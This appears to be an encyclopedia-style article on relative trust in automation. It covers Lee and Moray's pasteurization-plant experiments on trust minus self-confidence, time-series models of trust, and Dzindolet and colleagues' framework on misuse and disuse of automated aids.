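# Relative trust: how people divide control and decisions between themselves and automated aids

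## The choice between doing a task and leaving it to an aid

When people can either do a task themselves or leave it to an automated aid, they seem to compare how much they trust the aid with how much they trust themselves. Relative trust is the result of that comparison. The idea comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. The aid may be an automatic controller, a decision aid or an AI system, as long as it can do the task or advise on it.

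*A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020) uses a simulated milk pasteurization plant, rebuilt from an older experiment, in which a pump moves raw milk from a vat towards a heater. Milk that leaves the heater at between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius counts as product. Cooler milk returns to the vat, and hotter milk goes to waste. The operator can run the pump by hand, typing in each new target rate, or switch it to automatic, in which case a controller matches the pump to the rate at which milk enters the plant. An operator who thinks poorly of the controller has a reason to take over, but may still leave it on if they think even less of their own ability to set the rate by hand.

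### Trust is an attitude, reliance a behaviour

In their review *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as the attitude that an agent, either a machine or another person, will help someone reach their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Self-confidence is a person's belief in their own ability to do the same task without the aid. Reliance is behaviour, such as switching a controller on, leaving it on, or following its output.

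Researchers have not always distinguished trusting an aid from using it. Lee and See found that some defined trust as an expectation about another's conduct, some as a willingness to become vulnerable to another's actions, and some as the vulnerable state itself. They sorted these definitions using a scheme by the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. A pump operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to engage it or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect use. A researcher who infers trust from use counts the effects of all these factors as trust, which makes the claim that trust leads to use true by definition.

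The two also come apart in the data. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, collected published correlations between people's ratings of trust and what those people did with the aid. The weighted mean was 0.15, so that trust accounted for only about 2% of the variation in behaviour. Single results ran from −0.23 to 0.71, and the largest came from a group of six operators. The average mixes behaviours as different as turning a controller on and agreeing with an alarm, which makes it a poor estimate for any one of them, but it is low enough to rule out using either measure as a substitute for the other. A low figure is also what one would expect if people compare. Two operators with equal trust in the controller will act differently when one of them is much surer of their own hand, and a correlation with trust alone treats that difference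 as noise. (Patton's word for the behaviour is "dependence". "Reliance", in that vocabulary, means only agreeing with an aid that raises no alarm, whereas Lee and See use it for the whole range.)

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley introduced the standard terms for relying on automation too much or too little. Misuse is overreliance, and disuse is neglect or underuse, which they trace most often to false alarms. They also use the term abuse for cases where designers and managers automate a function without regard for the people who have to work with the result. Lee and See give examples of misuse and disuse. Pilots who trusted their autopilot failed to take over even as it crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected the automatic controllers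 and lost much of their potential benefit.

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, gives a standard for judging whether people rely on an aid too much or too little. A rational decision maker relies on the aid when that brings the greatest gain or the smallest loss. Disuse is failing to rely on it then, and misuse is relying on it when one's own judgement would do better. Both terms are therefore relative to the person. If an aid is right 85% of the time, a novice who is right 70% of the time does better to follow it, but an expert who is right 95% of the time would be misusing it. Hindsight doesn't count under this standard, so an operator who leaves a good controller on and has bad luck has not misused it. Accidents such as that of the Royal Majesty are for this reason weaker evidence of misuse than they look,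 because writers choose them for their outcomes.

### Handing over control and taking advice

Either the operator or the controller runs the pump at any moment. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, calls this trading of control, and airline pilots do it on every flight. They usually steer and manage altitude themselves at takeoff and may hand altitude to the automation during the climb. They often leave both to it in cruise and may take either back for the descent. Trading differs from sharing, in which person and machine work on one function at the same time, as when a lane-keeping system adds a little torque to the driver's steering.

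Taking advice from an aid differs from deciding whether to give it control, because the person has to decide how far to let the advice change their own opinion rather than who acts, and the change can be small. The aid gives advice, the person has or can form an opinion too, and the final judgement draws on both. The collision-avoidance system in an airliner works this way. When it predicts a mid-air collision, it tells the pilots to climb, for example. They should begin the manoeuvre within five seconds, but they may disregard the instruction if they are quite sure it is wrong.

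*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles, introduced a well-known ten-level scale of how much the machine decides and does without the person. The scale covers both taking advice from an aid and handing a task over to it. In the simplified form that Inagaki reprints, the person does everything at level 1. At levels 2 to 4 the computer gives advice, offering a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3, and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it in time. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first and informs the person afterwards, always at level 7, on request at level 8, and at its own discretion at level 9. At level 10 it acts alone and ignores the person. Somebody who hands over a task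 that they were doing unaided moves from level 1 to a level in the upper half of the scale.

Some automated aids are always present. Discretionary automation is different because people can switch it on or off, and theories of relative trust developed around it. Patton finds that earlier research describes the two kinds differently. How much people depend on an ever-present aid varies with its accuracy, the difficulty of the task, trust and past experience. A small body of work on discretionary aids found little effect of accuracy or difficulty, and pointed instead to the combination of trust and self-confidence.

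Two sets of experiments described by Dzindolet and colleagues show why it matters which decision a researcher studies. Students viewed some 200 slides of army terrain, each for about three quarters of a second, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. A computer routine, the "contrast detector", also gave a verdict on each slide. In one experiment, students saw the verdict before answering and could use it as advice. They erred with a probability of 0.27 when the detector was wrong and 0.13 when it was right, which Dzindolet and colleagues interpret as more misuse than disuse. In the other studies, students saw the verdict only after each answer, and at the end they chose whether their own decisions or the detector's would count towards a reward. Of those who had learned that the detector had done far better than they had, 81% chose their own decisions.

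So people appear to rely on the aid too much when it advises them and too little when it could do the task for them. This contrast is only suggestive, because it comes from separate experiments and the measure of misuse is flawed. A student who always followed a detector that was right 90% of the time would err on every slide the detector got wrong and on no others. That would look like extreme misuse, but the student would match the detector's accuracy, so following it would be sensible for someone who would be right only 80% of the time alone.

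### What delegation would gain

Suppose a person must either make all *N* decisions or delegate them all to an aid. The person is right with probability *h* and the aid with probability *a*, all errors are equally serious, and the effort of doing the task is ignored. On average, the person would make *N*(1 − *h*) errors and the aid *N*(1 − *a*). Delegating therefore saves *N*(*a* − *h*) errors on average, so it is the better choice exactly when *a* is greater than *h*.

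Suppose a person would make 40 errors over 200 decisions and an automated aid would make 20. Delegating the task would prevent 20 errors, but the person doesn't know either error rate. If they believe they would make 20 errors and the aid 30, they expect delegating to add 10 errors. Given these beliefs, they reasonably keep the task, and they make 20 more errors than the aid would have.

Neither mistake alone would have made the person prefer to do the task themselves. Someone who overrated themselves at 90% but correctly put the aid at 90% would have seen a tie, and someone who underrated the aid at 85% but knew their own reliability was 80% would still have delegated. Together, the mistakes came to 15 percentage points, which outweighed the aid's true advantage of 10. The choice depends only on which reliability the person judges to be higher, so errors matter only when they reverse the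 true order. A person can therefore be badly wrong about both reliabilities and still choose well. Someone who puts themselves at 60% and the aid at 70% is 20 points too low on each, but still delegates.

The example is close to a real result. Dzindolet and colleagues report an experiment by Moes and others in which college students learned that their aid had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials, yet 67% ignored its decisions. Misjudged reliability does not easily explain this, because the students knew the error counts. A full account of the choice needs something besides the two reliability estimates. Low stakes may be part of the reason. In the similar studies with the contrast detector, students earned 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct decision on ten randomly chosen trials. At the error rates in the example, a student who refused the aid would have lost one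 correct decision in ten, or 50 cents on average, which is a small amount to give up for keeping control of the decisions.

When some errors do more harm than others, the person and the aid should be compared by expected loss rather than by number of errors. Missing a soldier may be far worse than raising a false alarm, so an aid that makes fewer mistakes can still be the worse choice. This comparison also assumes that either the person or the aid decides every case. A person who can weigh their own judgment against the aid's in each case may do better than either alone, provided that the two err on different cases.

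Designers have long made the same comparison in advance. Inagaki describes a strategy called comparison allocation, which gives each function to whichever party does it better. Its best-known tool is a list that Fitts edited in 1951 of what people and machines each do well. Critics found the list too general, and Sheridan objected that using it requires data on the particular context, which mostly do not exist. A measured advantage may also not last, because operators tire and come under time pressure. An operator who decides at the pump can allow for current conditions, which a list cannot, but has only a rough idea of the two error rates.

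### Muir's theory, and what it left out

Muir's theory of how operators come to trust automation, set out in 1987 and 1994, was the first developed theory on the subject, and it did not include this comparison. Muir drew on two accounts of trust between people. Barber defined trust as a set of expectations: that the natural and moral order will persist, that others will perform their roles competently, and that they will honour their duty to put another's interests before their own. Rempel and colleagues studied how trust grows in close relationships. Lee explains that Muir combined the two accounts in a table, with the kinds of expectation as rows and three stages of experience as columns.

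Muir expected an operator's trust in a machine to develop in three stages: predictability, dependability and faith. The operator of a pump first notices that its controller responds in the same way each time. With longer acquaintance, the operator comes to regard the whole machine as dependable, and eventually expects it to cope with situations in which they have never seen it work. Muir's later experiments with Moray found a different order, with faith first. Muir also expected trust to fall quickly after a failure and to recover slowly while the machine ran without error.

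Dzindolet and colleagues argue that an aid's predicted reliability is meaningful only when compared with a standard of performance. Knowing that a controller is right nine times in ten does not tell an operator whether to switch it on, because the operator might do better by hand. If trust goes along with predicted reliability, it seems to follow that operators will use the automation they trust and run by hand what they distrust, but this prediction leaves out how well they would do the task themselves. Dzindolet and colleagues make the same objection to a later model by Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman, which equates trust with the perceived probability that the system will perform reliably.

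Suppose two operators both rate their trust in the pump controller at 7 out of 10, but one rates their own skill with the pump at 9 and the other at 4. Muir's theory in its simple form predicts the same behaviour from both. A theory in which operators compare their trust in the controller with their confidence in themselves predicts that the first will run the pump by hand and the second will leave it on automatic.

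Trust alone still predicts an operator's choice well when self-confidence holds steady, because every change in trust is then also a change in relative trust. The two theories' predictions differ when self-confidence changes. For example, a fault that upsets the pump under both automatic and manual control may lower operators' trust in the controller and their confidence in their own skill by the same amount. If operators choose by comparing the two, they then have no reason to switch, however far trust has fallen. Testing this requires asking operators for both judgements and separately recording what they do, as John Lee's dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, did in four experiments.

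## Trust minus self-confidence: the pasteurization plant experiments

Lee did this work with Neville Moray, who chaired his dissertation committee and whose group at Toronto had earlier produced Muir's studies. They published it in two articles, in 1992 and 1994. In the first, they mainly examined what makes operators' trust rise and fall, and proposed at the end that operators weigh trust against self-confidence. In the second, they measured both and related them to the use of automatic controllers.

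### The plant, the faults and the ratings

Operators ran a simulated orange juice pasteurization plant with three subsystems. They could control each subsystem by hand or leave it to an automatic controller, in any combination, and switching took little effort. Dzindolet and colleagues describe sessions of two hours a day for three days, during which one of the subsystems failed periodically. It failed under both manual and automatic control, so operators could not avoid the fault by switching modes.

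Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024) describe in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* how a pump failed for a single trial on one day and for every trial on another. Operators got no explanation, so they had to judge the plant by how well it ran.

Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023) state in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* that each operator completed 60 trials and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each one. Dzindolet and colleagues place the questionnaire at the end of each session. Ratings after every trial are more likely, because three ratings per person would be far too few for the analyses Lee and Moray later did. With 60 trials in six hours, each trial lasted six minutes at most, so operators still remembered the latest fault clearly when they rated their trust.

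The instructions, which Dekarske and colleagues quote, asked operators to assess "the plant's performance" on predictability, dependability, faith and trust. (The first three are Muir's stages of trust.) Dekarske and colleagues suspect that this wording led people to tie their trust to the plant's output and disregard outside causes. Also, when an operator runs a pump by hand, the plant's performance depends partly on the operator, so a low rating after a bad trial may reflect disappointment with themselves as much as distrust of a controller. The later experiments are less open to this objection because they asked separately about trust and self-confidence.

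### How faults and output move trust

Lee and Moray first fitted linear regressions to the trust ratings. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues report that the predictors were whether a fault had occurred and how well the plant had performed, measured as total output divided by total input. Because a fault would normally reduce output too, the need for both terms suggests that faults lowered operators' trust by more than the lost output alone would explain.

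A regression of this kind gives the operator no memory. Two trials with the same output and no fault receive the same predicted trust, even if one comes after an hour of smooth running and the other comes straight after a breakdown. Lee and Moray therefore turned to a time-series model, which they called a "trust transfer function". It converts a history of faults and output into a history of trust:

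*T*(*t*) = φ₁*T*(*t* − 1) + *A*₁*P*(*t*) + *A*₁φ₂*P*(*t* − 1) + *A*₂*F*(*t*) + *A*₂φ₃*F*(*t* − 1) + *a*(*t*)

Here *T*(*t*) is trust after trial *t*, *P* is the plant's performance, and *F* marks whether a fault occurred. The constant φ₁ is the fraction of trust that carries over from the previous trial. Performance has weight *A*₁, and a fault has weight *A*₂, which should be negative. The constants φ₂ and φ₃ determine how much the previous trial's performance and fault still directly affect trust. The last term, *a*(*t*), is random noise. This kind of model is called ARMAV, for autoregressive moving average vector. "Autoregressive" means that a quantity's past values help predict its present value.

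An example with invented values shows how the equation behaves. Trust has settled at 8, performance holds steady, φ₁ is 0.6, and φ₃ is zero. A fault immediately lowers trust by 2 points, and trust then moves as follows.

| Trial, counted from the start of the fault | Trust when the fault lasts one trial | Trust when the fault continues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 4.1 |
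| 4 | 7.6 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 7.7 | 3.4 |

After a brief fault, trust recovers in smaller and smaller steps. Under a continuing fault, it keeps falling until it levels off at 3, because each new failure adds to the remaining effects of earlier ones. A positive φ₃ would slow the recovery and a negative one would speed it up. The real ratings had this general shape. According to Lee's dissertation, the effects of both transient and continuous faults spread over several trials.

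In Lee's model, only the current and previous trials enter the equation directly, but older trials still affect trust through *T*(*t* − 1). With a carry-over of 0.6, a fault keeps 22% of its original effect after three trials and 8% after five. Kelly, Boardman and colleagues (2003) therefore go a little too far in *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, a review for the European air traffic agency Eurocontrol, when they take the model to mean that operators bring a certain level of trust to each session and that afterwards only the one or two latest experiences have any effect.

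Trust also seems to fall much more when automation fails than it rises when automation succeeds. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) draws this conclusion from the plant experiments and several later studies. The transfer function allows for this difference, since a fault lowers trust both through its own term and through lost output, whereas a good trial can raise trust only through output.

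Dekarske and colleagues tested whether memory improves predictions of trust in a different task. They had 80 people search a screen for odd circles alongside an automated searcher, whose colour determined whether it reported 20%, 50% or 100% of the odd circles it had found. For people who met searchers of differing capability in quick succession, a time-series model predicted trust moderately better than an ordinary regression. These participants could not hand over the task or take it back, so the result supports the equation for trust but is not evidence about how people choose a mode.

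Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that the transfer function does not explain why trust should be a simple sum of past trust, performance and faults. They add that it may apply only to the experiment that produced it, because it needs a definite measure of performance and record of faults. In the plant, the performance measure is output divided by input. A user of a navigation system or a medical aid may have no comparable measure, or at least not one that is updated every six minutes.

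### Why trust alone was not enough

The transfer function predicts what operators will say about their trust, but not when they will take over by hand. Lee and Moray examined how operators responded to faults and concluded that the operators' choice of control mode depended on both their trust in the automation and their confidence in controlling the plant themselves. On a simple reading of Muir's theory, operators would take over whenever their trust dropped low enough.

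Operators sometimes used automation that they had good reason to distrust, and these cases are the most telling. *Understanding Is Key*, an analysis of trust in a real-world automation system, reports that people in the pasteurization plant turned to the automatic controllers when they could no longer manage the plant by hand, for example during faults. The controllers were unreliable at these moments but still useful. On a theory of trust alone, switching them on then is a mistake, or at least hard to explain.

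Lee and Moray formed the idea from the strategies they had observed, so they could not use the same observations to test it.

### From a difference to a probability

In the 1994 article's experiments, operators rated both their trust and their self-confidence. They generally used an automatic controller when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence, and ran the subsystem by hand when their self-confidence was higher. Lee and Moray expressed this comparison as trust minus self-confidence, or *T* − *SC*. Use of the controllers followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against this difference.

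The logistic function is the usual way to describe such a curve. If *p* is the probability that an operator uses the controller, then

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*T* − *SC* − *b*)))

The constant *b* is the difference at which the operator is equally likely to choose either mode. It is zero for someone without a bias, positive for someone who prefers manual control, and negative for someone who prefers automation. The constant *k* is the steepness of the curve. When *k* is very large, the operator always follows the higher rating, and when it is close to zero, the ratings hardly affect the choice.

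If *k* is 1 and *b* is 0, values invented for illustration, an operator with *T* = 7 and *SC* = 5 has a difference of +2, and the formula gives a probability of 0.88 that they use the controller. With *T* = 5 and *SC* = 7, the difference is −2 and the probability is 0.12. The difference falls by four points between the two cases because trust falls by two and self-confidence rises by two.

A change in the difference between trust and self-confidence matters most when an operator is nearly undecided. In the illustration, raising the difference from 0 to 2 increases the probability of use by 38 percentage points, from 50% to 88%, while raising it from 2 to 4 adds only about 10. Nearly undecided operators should therefore react to small events, while those who strongly prefer one mode should keep to it through quite large ones. A bias shifts the whole curve sideways. If *b* were 2, the operator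 with *T* = 7 and *SC* = 5 would be equally likely to use the controller or run the pump by hand.

Subtracting self-confidence from trust makes the strong assumption that one point of each is worth the same, and it discards the level of both ratings. An operator who rates trust at 9 and self-confidence at 7 gets the same prediction as one who rates them at 4 and 2, although the second has a poor opinion of both options and might prefer to stop the plant or call for help. The experiment offered only the two modes, so it could not reveal such a preference. Difference scores also have statistical drawbacks, but they remain popular, no doubt because two questions are quick to ask. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, for instance, people compared photographs of faces with the help of a simulated recognition system, and the main measure of relative trust was their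 rating of the system from 0 to 10 minus their rating of their own ability. In a simulated warehouse, Patton found that people used automation more when their trust was higher and their self-confidence lower, as the rule predicts.

### How much of the fit comes from trust and self-confidence

The S-shaped curve relates use to the ratings without regard to what the operator was doing beforehand. For the course of events over time, Lee and Moray fitted another ARMAV model, this time to use of the controllers. In outline it is

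*U*(*t*) = *c*₁*U*(*t* − 1) + *c*₂[*T*(*t*) − *SC*(*t*)] + *c*₃*B* + *e*(*t*)

*U*(*t*) is how much the operator used a given controller in trial *t*. The first term on the right is past use, since someone who left the controller on in the last trial will probably leave it on in this one. The next term compares trust with self-confidence. *B* is the individual bias, each person's fixed leaning towards manual or automatic control, and *e*(*t*) is what the other terms leave unexplained. Each *c* is a weight estimated from the data.

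According to Lee's dissertation, the model explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in how much operators used the controllers. That is very high for a model of human choice, but it is not comparable to the roughly 2% that trust alone explained in the studies Patton collected, because this model also takes into account who the operator is and what they did a few minutes earlier.

Past use can predict present use well even when trust and self-confidence have no effect. If a controller is on in half of all trials and operators change its mode between one trial and the next 5% of the time, the previous mode correlates with the present one at 0.9 and accounts for 81% of the variance. If they change it 10% of the time, the previous mode accounts for 64%. Both percentages fall within the range that the dissertation reports. Individual bias can also produce an excellent fit. If two operators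 always leave the controller on and two never use it, a term for personal bias fits the data perfectly.

A high overall fit is therefore weak evidence that the comparison affects use. The comparison may still matter, though, because past use is itself a product of earlier choices. If an operator turned on the controller in trial 10 because trust had overtaken self-confidence, the model would attribute use in trial 11 largely to past use, even though the operator's attitudes in trial 10 explain both. For the same reason, a small *c*₂ can conceal a large effect. If *c*₁ is 0.8, a lasting rise of one point in *T* − *SC* eventually changes use by five times as much as it did in the first trial. An operator's bias may also overlap with the ratings, since someone who dislikes automation will probably report little trust in it. Statistical analysis alone cannot assign the variance that the terms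 share to one of them.

Fitting the model with and without *T* − *SC* would show how much that term adds beyond past use and bias. A stricter test would use only the trials in which an operator changed mode, because past use predicts those trials wrongly. The percentages from the full model are an upper limit on the contribution of *T* − *SC*, which could be much smaller.

Another doubt is that the model may explain behaviour using ratings given after it. In the 1992 experiment, operators gave their ratings after each trial, and they may have done the same in the later experiments. According to Patton, Sheridan suggested in 1989 that depending on automation can itself raise trust, because people want to trust what they depend on. An operator who has just left the pump on automatic for six minutes may rate the controller more highly for that reason. Ratings from the previous trial would be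 a cleaner predictor.

However, the model again described how operators used the automation when the third experiment in Lee's dissertation repeated the second under different fault conditions. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, describe the earlier time-series and regression models as primarily statistical models fitted to data, but a formula that only captured accidents of one data set would be unlikely to do well in another. Habit and bias would also carry over to a new experiment, though, so the replication supports the model as a whole more than it supports *T* − *SC*. The third experiment also found that operators' individual biases corresponded to their general attitudes towards automation, so the bias term has some psychological meaning and is not just a number chosen to improve the fit.

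### Operators rarely changed mode

Dzindolet and colleagues report that once operators had assigned a subsystem to manual or automatic control, they were unlikely to change that decision during the session, even after a failure. Operators also differed strongly, with some tending towards manual control and others towards automation. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that a scale by Singh and others, which measures a person's propensity to misuse automated aids, might have predicted each operator's tendency.

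They regard the rarity of mode changes as inconsistent with Muir's theory. However, trust did fall after faults in the plant, as Muir had predicted, even though operators rarely changed mode in response. The finding therefore counts against the assumption that use tracks trust, but largely not against Muir's account of trust itself.

Comparing trust with self-confidence can explain some of this persistence. On the illustrative curve, an operator with *T* = 8 and *SC* = 5 has a 95% probability of using the controller. A fault that lowers trust by 2 points reduces that probability to 73%, so the operator will still usually leave the controller on. If the same fault also lowers self-confidence by 2 points, which is possible in a plant where the pump failed in either mode, the probability stays at 95%. Kelly and colleagues conclude from research by Moray's group that unreliability strongly affects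 trust, but affects self-confidence only in some conditions, depending on how easily operators can tell their own effect on the system from that of the automation.

Even so, persistence through repeated failures suggests that something else keeps operators in their current mode. The past-use term in the 1994 model describes this tendency but does not explain it, and later models, such as Gao and Lee's, explicitly include inertia. Operators might keep a mode out of habit, to avoid the effort of reconsidering, or because they expect the fault to pass.

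An operator who loses trust in a controller may leave it on but watch it more closely. In the fourth experiment in Lee's dissertation, operators monitored untrusted automation more often, and certain sequences of monitoring were associated with poor performance. A record of only each subsystem's mode would not distinguish a worried operator who checks the pump every few seconds from a contented one who ignores it. Closer monitoring may also be a sensible response to doubt, because it lets operators gather evidence before giving up a controller that might still perform better than they would by hand.

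### A human partner in place of the machine

Lee and Moray's operators could delegate work only to a machine. Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000), in *The dynamics of trust*, asked whether people use the same comparison when they believe a person will take over the task. In two experiments with a simulated process plant, participants could delegate some subsystems to what the instructions called auxiliary control. For some participants this meant automation, and for others a supposed human operator.

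With automation, the results resembled those from the pasteurization plant. Faults reduced trust, and trust recovered when the automation ran without error. Kelly and colleagues report a similar pattern for self-confidence. Trust fell abruptly. Lewandowsky and colleagues considered this reasonable in an industrial plant, and possibly essential where a fault calls for immediate action, as on a flight deck.

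In the first experiment, participants who trusted their partner more delegated more work, whether they believed the partner was a person or a machine, but a given difference in trust changed their decisions less when they believed it was a person. The comparison that Lee and Moray proposed therefore seems to apply to human partners too, although something besides trust has more influence on delegation to a person than to a machine.

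The second experiment identified one such factor, participants' beliefs about how trustworthy they appeared to their partner. These beliefs strongly affected how participants allocated tasks when they thought they were working with a person, but not when they were working with automation. Such a belief differs from self-confidence, because a participant may feel sure of running a pump well and still suspect that a colleague thinks otherwise. *T* − *SC* omits it because both ratings are the participant's own opinions of who can do the job. A participant who delegates to a controller has no colleague's opinion to consider, which may be why the two ratings come closer to predicting the choice when the partner is a machine.

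## Perceived utility: the framework of Dzindolet and colleagues

Lee and Moray took operators' trust and self-confidence as given and asked how the difference between them affected the use of a controller. The 2001 framework of Dzindolet and colleagues sets out how people arrive at these two judgements, why the judgements are often wrong, and what else influences whether people use an aid. As military background, *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (Dzindolet and others, 2001) describes two aids meant to keep soldiers from firing on their own side. A gunner sends a microwave or laser signal towards a possible target, and a returned signal identifies the target as a friend. Such an aid reduces deaths only if gunners rely on it when they should.

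The framework borrows from research on groups, which often produce less than their members could. Psychologists attribute this loss to cognitive, social and motivational processes. Dzindolet and colleagues treat a person and an automated aid as a group, and match these processes with three explanations of misuse that Mosier and Skitka offered in 1996. People may adopt the aid's answer to save themselves thought (cognitive), defer to the aid as an authority (social), or feel less responsible because they share the task (motivational). Relative trust belongs to the social process, but the other two processes can also make a person rely on the aid more or less.

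### How two biases distort the comparison

An aid and its user each have an actual reliability, which nobody knows exactly. In the framework, the user estimates both, and each estimate is typically biased. People expect too much of machines, which Dzindolet and colleagues call a bias toward automation, and they overrate their own performance. The biased estimates are the perceived reliability of the aid, or trust in the aid, and the perceived reliability of manual operation, or trust in oneself. The user compares the two to arrive at the aid's perceived utility, which is high when the aid seems better than the user and low when it seems worse. Users who overestimate the aid's utility tend toward misuse, and those who underestimate it tend toward disuse.

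Overestimating the aid makes people rely on it more, while overestimating themselves makes them rely on it less. Suppose an aid is right 80% of the time and its user 75%. If the user overestimates both by ten points, they compare 90% with 85% and still correctly choose the aid. If experience then corrects their estimate of the aid but not of themselves, they compare 80% with 85% and wrongly reject it. Correcting only one of the two errors can therefore make the decision worse.

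Dzindolet and colleagues measured the bias toward automation with the slides of army terrain described earlier. They told some students that the contrast detector would help them, and others that they would see the previous participant's decisions. They told both groups that the aid was not perfect. On average, students predicted that the machine would make 14.19 errors on the coming 200 slides and that the person would make 46.17, so they expected the machine to be right about 93% of the time and a fellow student about 77%. However, Dzindolet and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people had negative first expectations of automation.

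Their evidence that people overrate themselves is less direct. It comes from general social psychology, which has found that people exaggerate their share of a joint product, overestimate how many tasks they can finish in a given time, and are overconfident in negotiations. These findings don't show how well the students thought they could spot soldiers. That matters because the students forecast 77% for the previous participant, 16 points below their forecast for the machine. They would have had to rate themselves far above the previous participant to consider themselves the machine's equal before the first slide.

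The comparison implies that people will not use a more reliable aid more unless they come to see it as more reliable than themselves. Dzindolet and colleagues use this threshold to explain why some experiments found that reliability affected reliance and others did not. In one of their own experiments, students worked with a detector that they knew to be right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, and relied on it about equally in each case. The threshold can explain this result only if nearly all students thought their own accuracy was above 90% or below 60%, which seems unlikely given how briefly they saw each slide. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest a more plausible explanation, which is that students learned the detector's accuracy early on and it might have influenced them more if they had received feedback after every slide.

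Two monitoring studies by Parasuraman, Singh and Molloy are also hard to reconcile with the threshold. Participants performed two flight-simulation tasks by hand while automation handled a third, watching for faults. They relied on the automation too much when its reliability was constant, whether at 87.5% or 56.25%, but more appropriately when it alternated between these two values every ten minutes. The alternating system's average reliability was about 72%, between the two constant levels, so average reliability cannot explain the difference. Singh and colleagues thought that the fluctuations had made people more sceptical and hence more watchful. The framework can treat this as an effect on perceived reliability only if perceived reliability depends on how consistent the aid is as well as how often it is right.

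### High expectations and visible errors

In the coupon studies, 81% of the students who knew that the detector had a far better record than theirs still chose to have their reward depend on their own decisions. If students expected so much of the detector at first, something during or after the 200 slides must have made them less willing to rely on it.

Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) gave a fuller account of this work, covering three experiments and nearly 275 students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The article appears to be the published form of the manuscript on which the 2001 framework drew for its coupon studies, so it does not independently confirm them. It adds a comparison between automated and human aids. Students favoured automated aids when answering questions, but in their choices they were more likely to disuse an automated aid than a human one.

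To explain the discrepancy, the article proposes that people have a "perfect automation" schema, a prior belief that machines hardly ever err. Suppose an aid, whether a machine or a fellow student, makes 30 errors in 200 slides. Someone who expected 14 errors from the machine would be disappointed, while someone who expected 46 from the student would be pleasantly surprised. If people simply updated their estimates, both would end up near the true accuracy of 85%. For the schema to explain the discrepancy, people must overcorrect and judge an imperfect machine to be worse than it is.

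In the 2001 framework, the first bias, a favourable expectation of machines, makes the aid seem more reliable, so people are more likely to use it. With the schema, the same expectation makes people more likely to use the aid before they have seen it fail and less likely to use it afterwards. Predictions of use then depend on how much of the aid's work the person has seen, which the framework does not include as a variable.

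Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, studied this change over time in three further studies at Cameron. Students with little experience of the aid considered it trustworthy and reliable. After they had seen it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had received an explanation of why the aid might err. An explanation presumably limits what a mistake implies. A student who knows that the detector looks for contrasts can blame a false alarm on a misleading shadow and need not conclude that the detector is poor in general. (Research on advice later described a similar reaction to errors as algorithm aversion.)

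Explanations also increased trust and reliance when the aid did not deserve them. Using explanations to reduce disuse therefore risks causing misuse, because they cover why errors happen but not how often. Information about how often errors happen can also reduce disuse. In a 2000 study, Dzindolet, Beck and Pierce found that students disused the detector less when they received feedback on its superior performance after each slide, at the end of the session, or both. Such feedback corrects students' estimates of both their own performance and the detector's, so the result does not show which of the two biases caused the disuse.

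*Type of automation failure* (2004), a Georgia Tech thesis, also found that people often perceive a decision aid as less reliable than it is. False alarms reduced their trust significantly more than misses did.

### Control and fairness as reasons to refuse

Dzindolet and colleagues asked students to justify their coupon choice in writing. In one experiment, 23% said they refused the detector because they trusted it less than they trusted themselves. This is almost how the theory words relative trust, though the students had no reason to know the theory. But so small a share does not support the idea that everyone consciously compares two reliabilities, although people may not know why they chose as they did, and a justification written afterwards may differ from the cause.

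Of the students who had learned that they and the aid had made about the same number of errors, 71% justified keeping their own decisions by saying that relying on the aid would not earn them more. This is correct, but it does not explain why they preferred their own decisions, which would not earn them more either. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that self-reliance gave the students an illusion of control. According to the psychologist Ellen Langer, people often behave illogically to get this feeling. The students did not mention it directly in their written reasons, and a simpler habit, such as treating one's own answer as the default, would also lead them to choose their own decisions when the aid was about as accurate.

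Other students felt they ought to rely on themselves. One wrote that it seemed more "fair" for the coupons to depend on their own performance. This sense of moral obligation appeared in the reasons of 44% of those with a human aid but only 17% of those with a machine, a statistically significant difference. Perhaps taking credit for a fellow student's work feels more like cheating. So moral obligation can't explain why students disused machines more than human aids, because it would have had the opposite effect.

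Either a desire for control or a sense of obligation could therefore explain the same choice. If people want control, they should accept an aid more readily when they can overrule or adjust it. If they want to earn what they receive, being able to adjust the aid should matter less than whether the reward depends on effort or skill. The coupon studies did not vary either of these conditions, so they cannot show how much each motive contributes.

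Both motives also complicate the definition of disuse. By the framework's standard, a student who turns down the better detector has failed to maximise gains. That is true only if coupons are all the student values, because a student who would rather earn three dollars from their own work than four from the detector's has not miscalculated.

### Automation bias and the measurement of misuse

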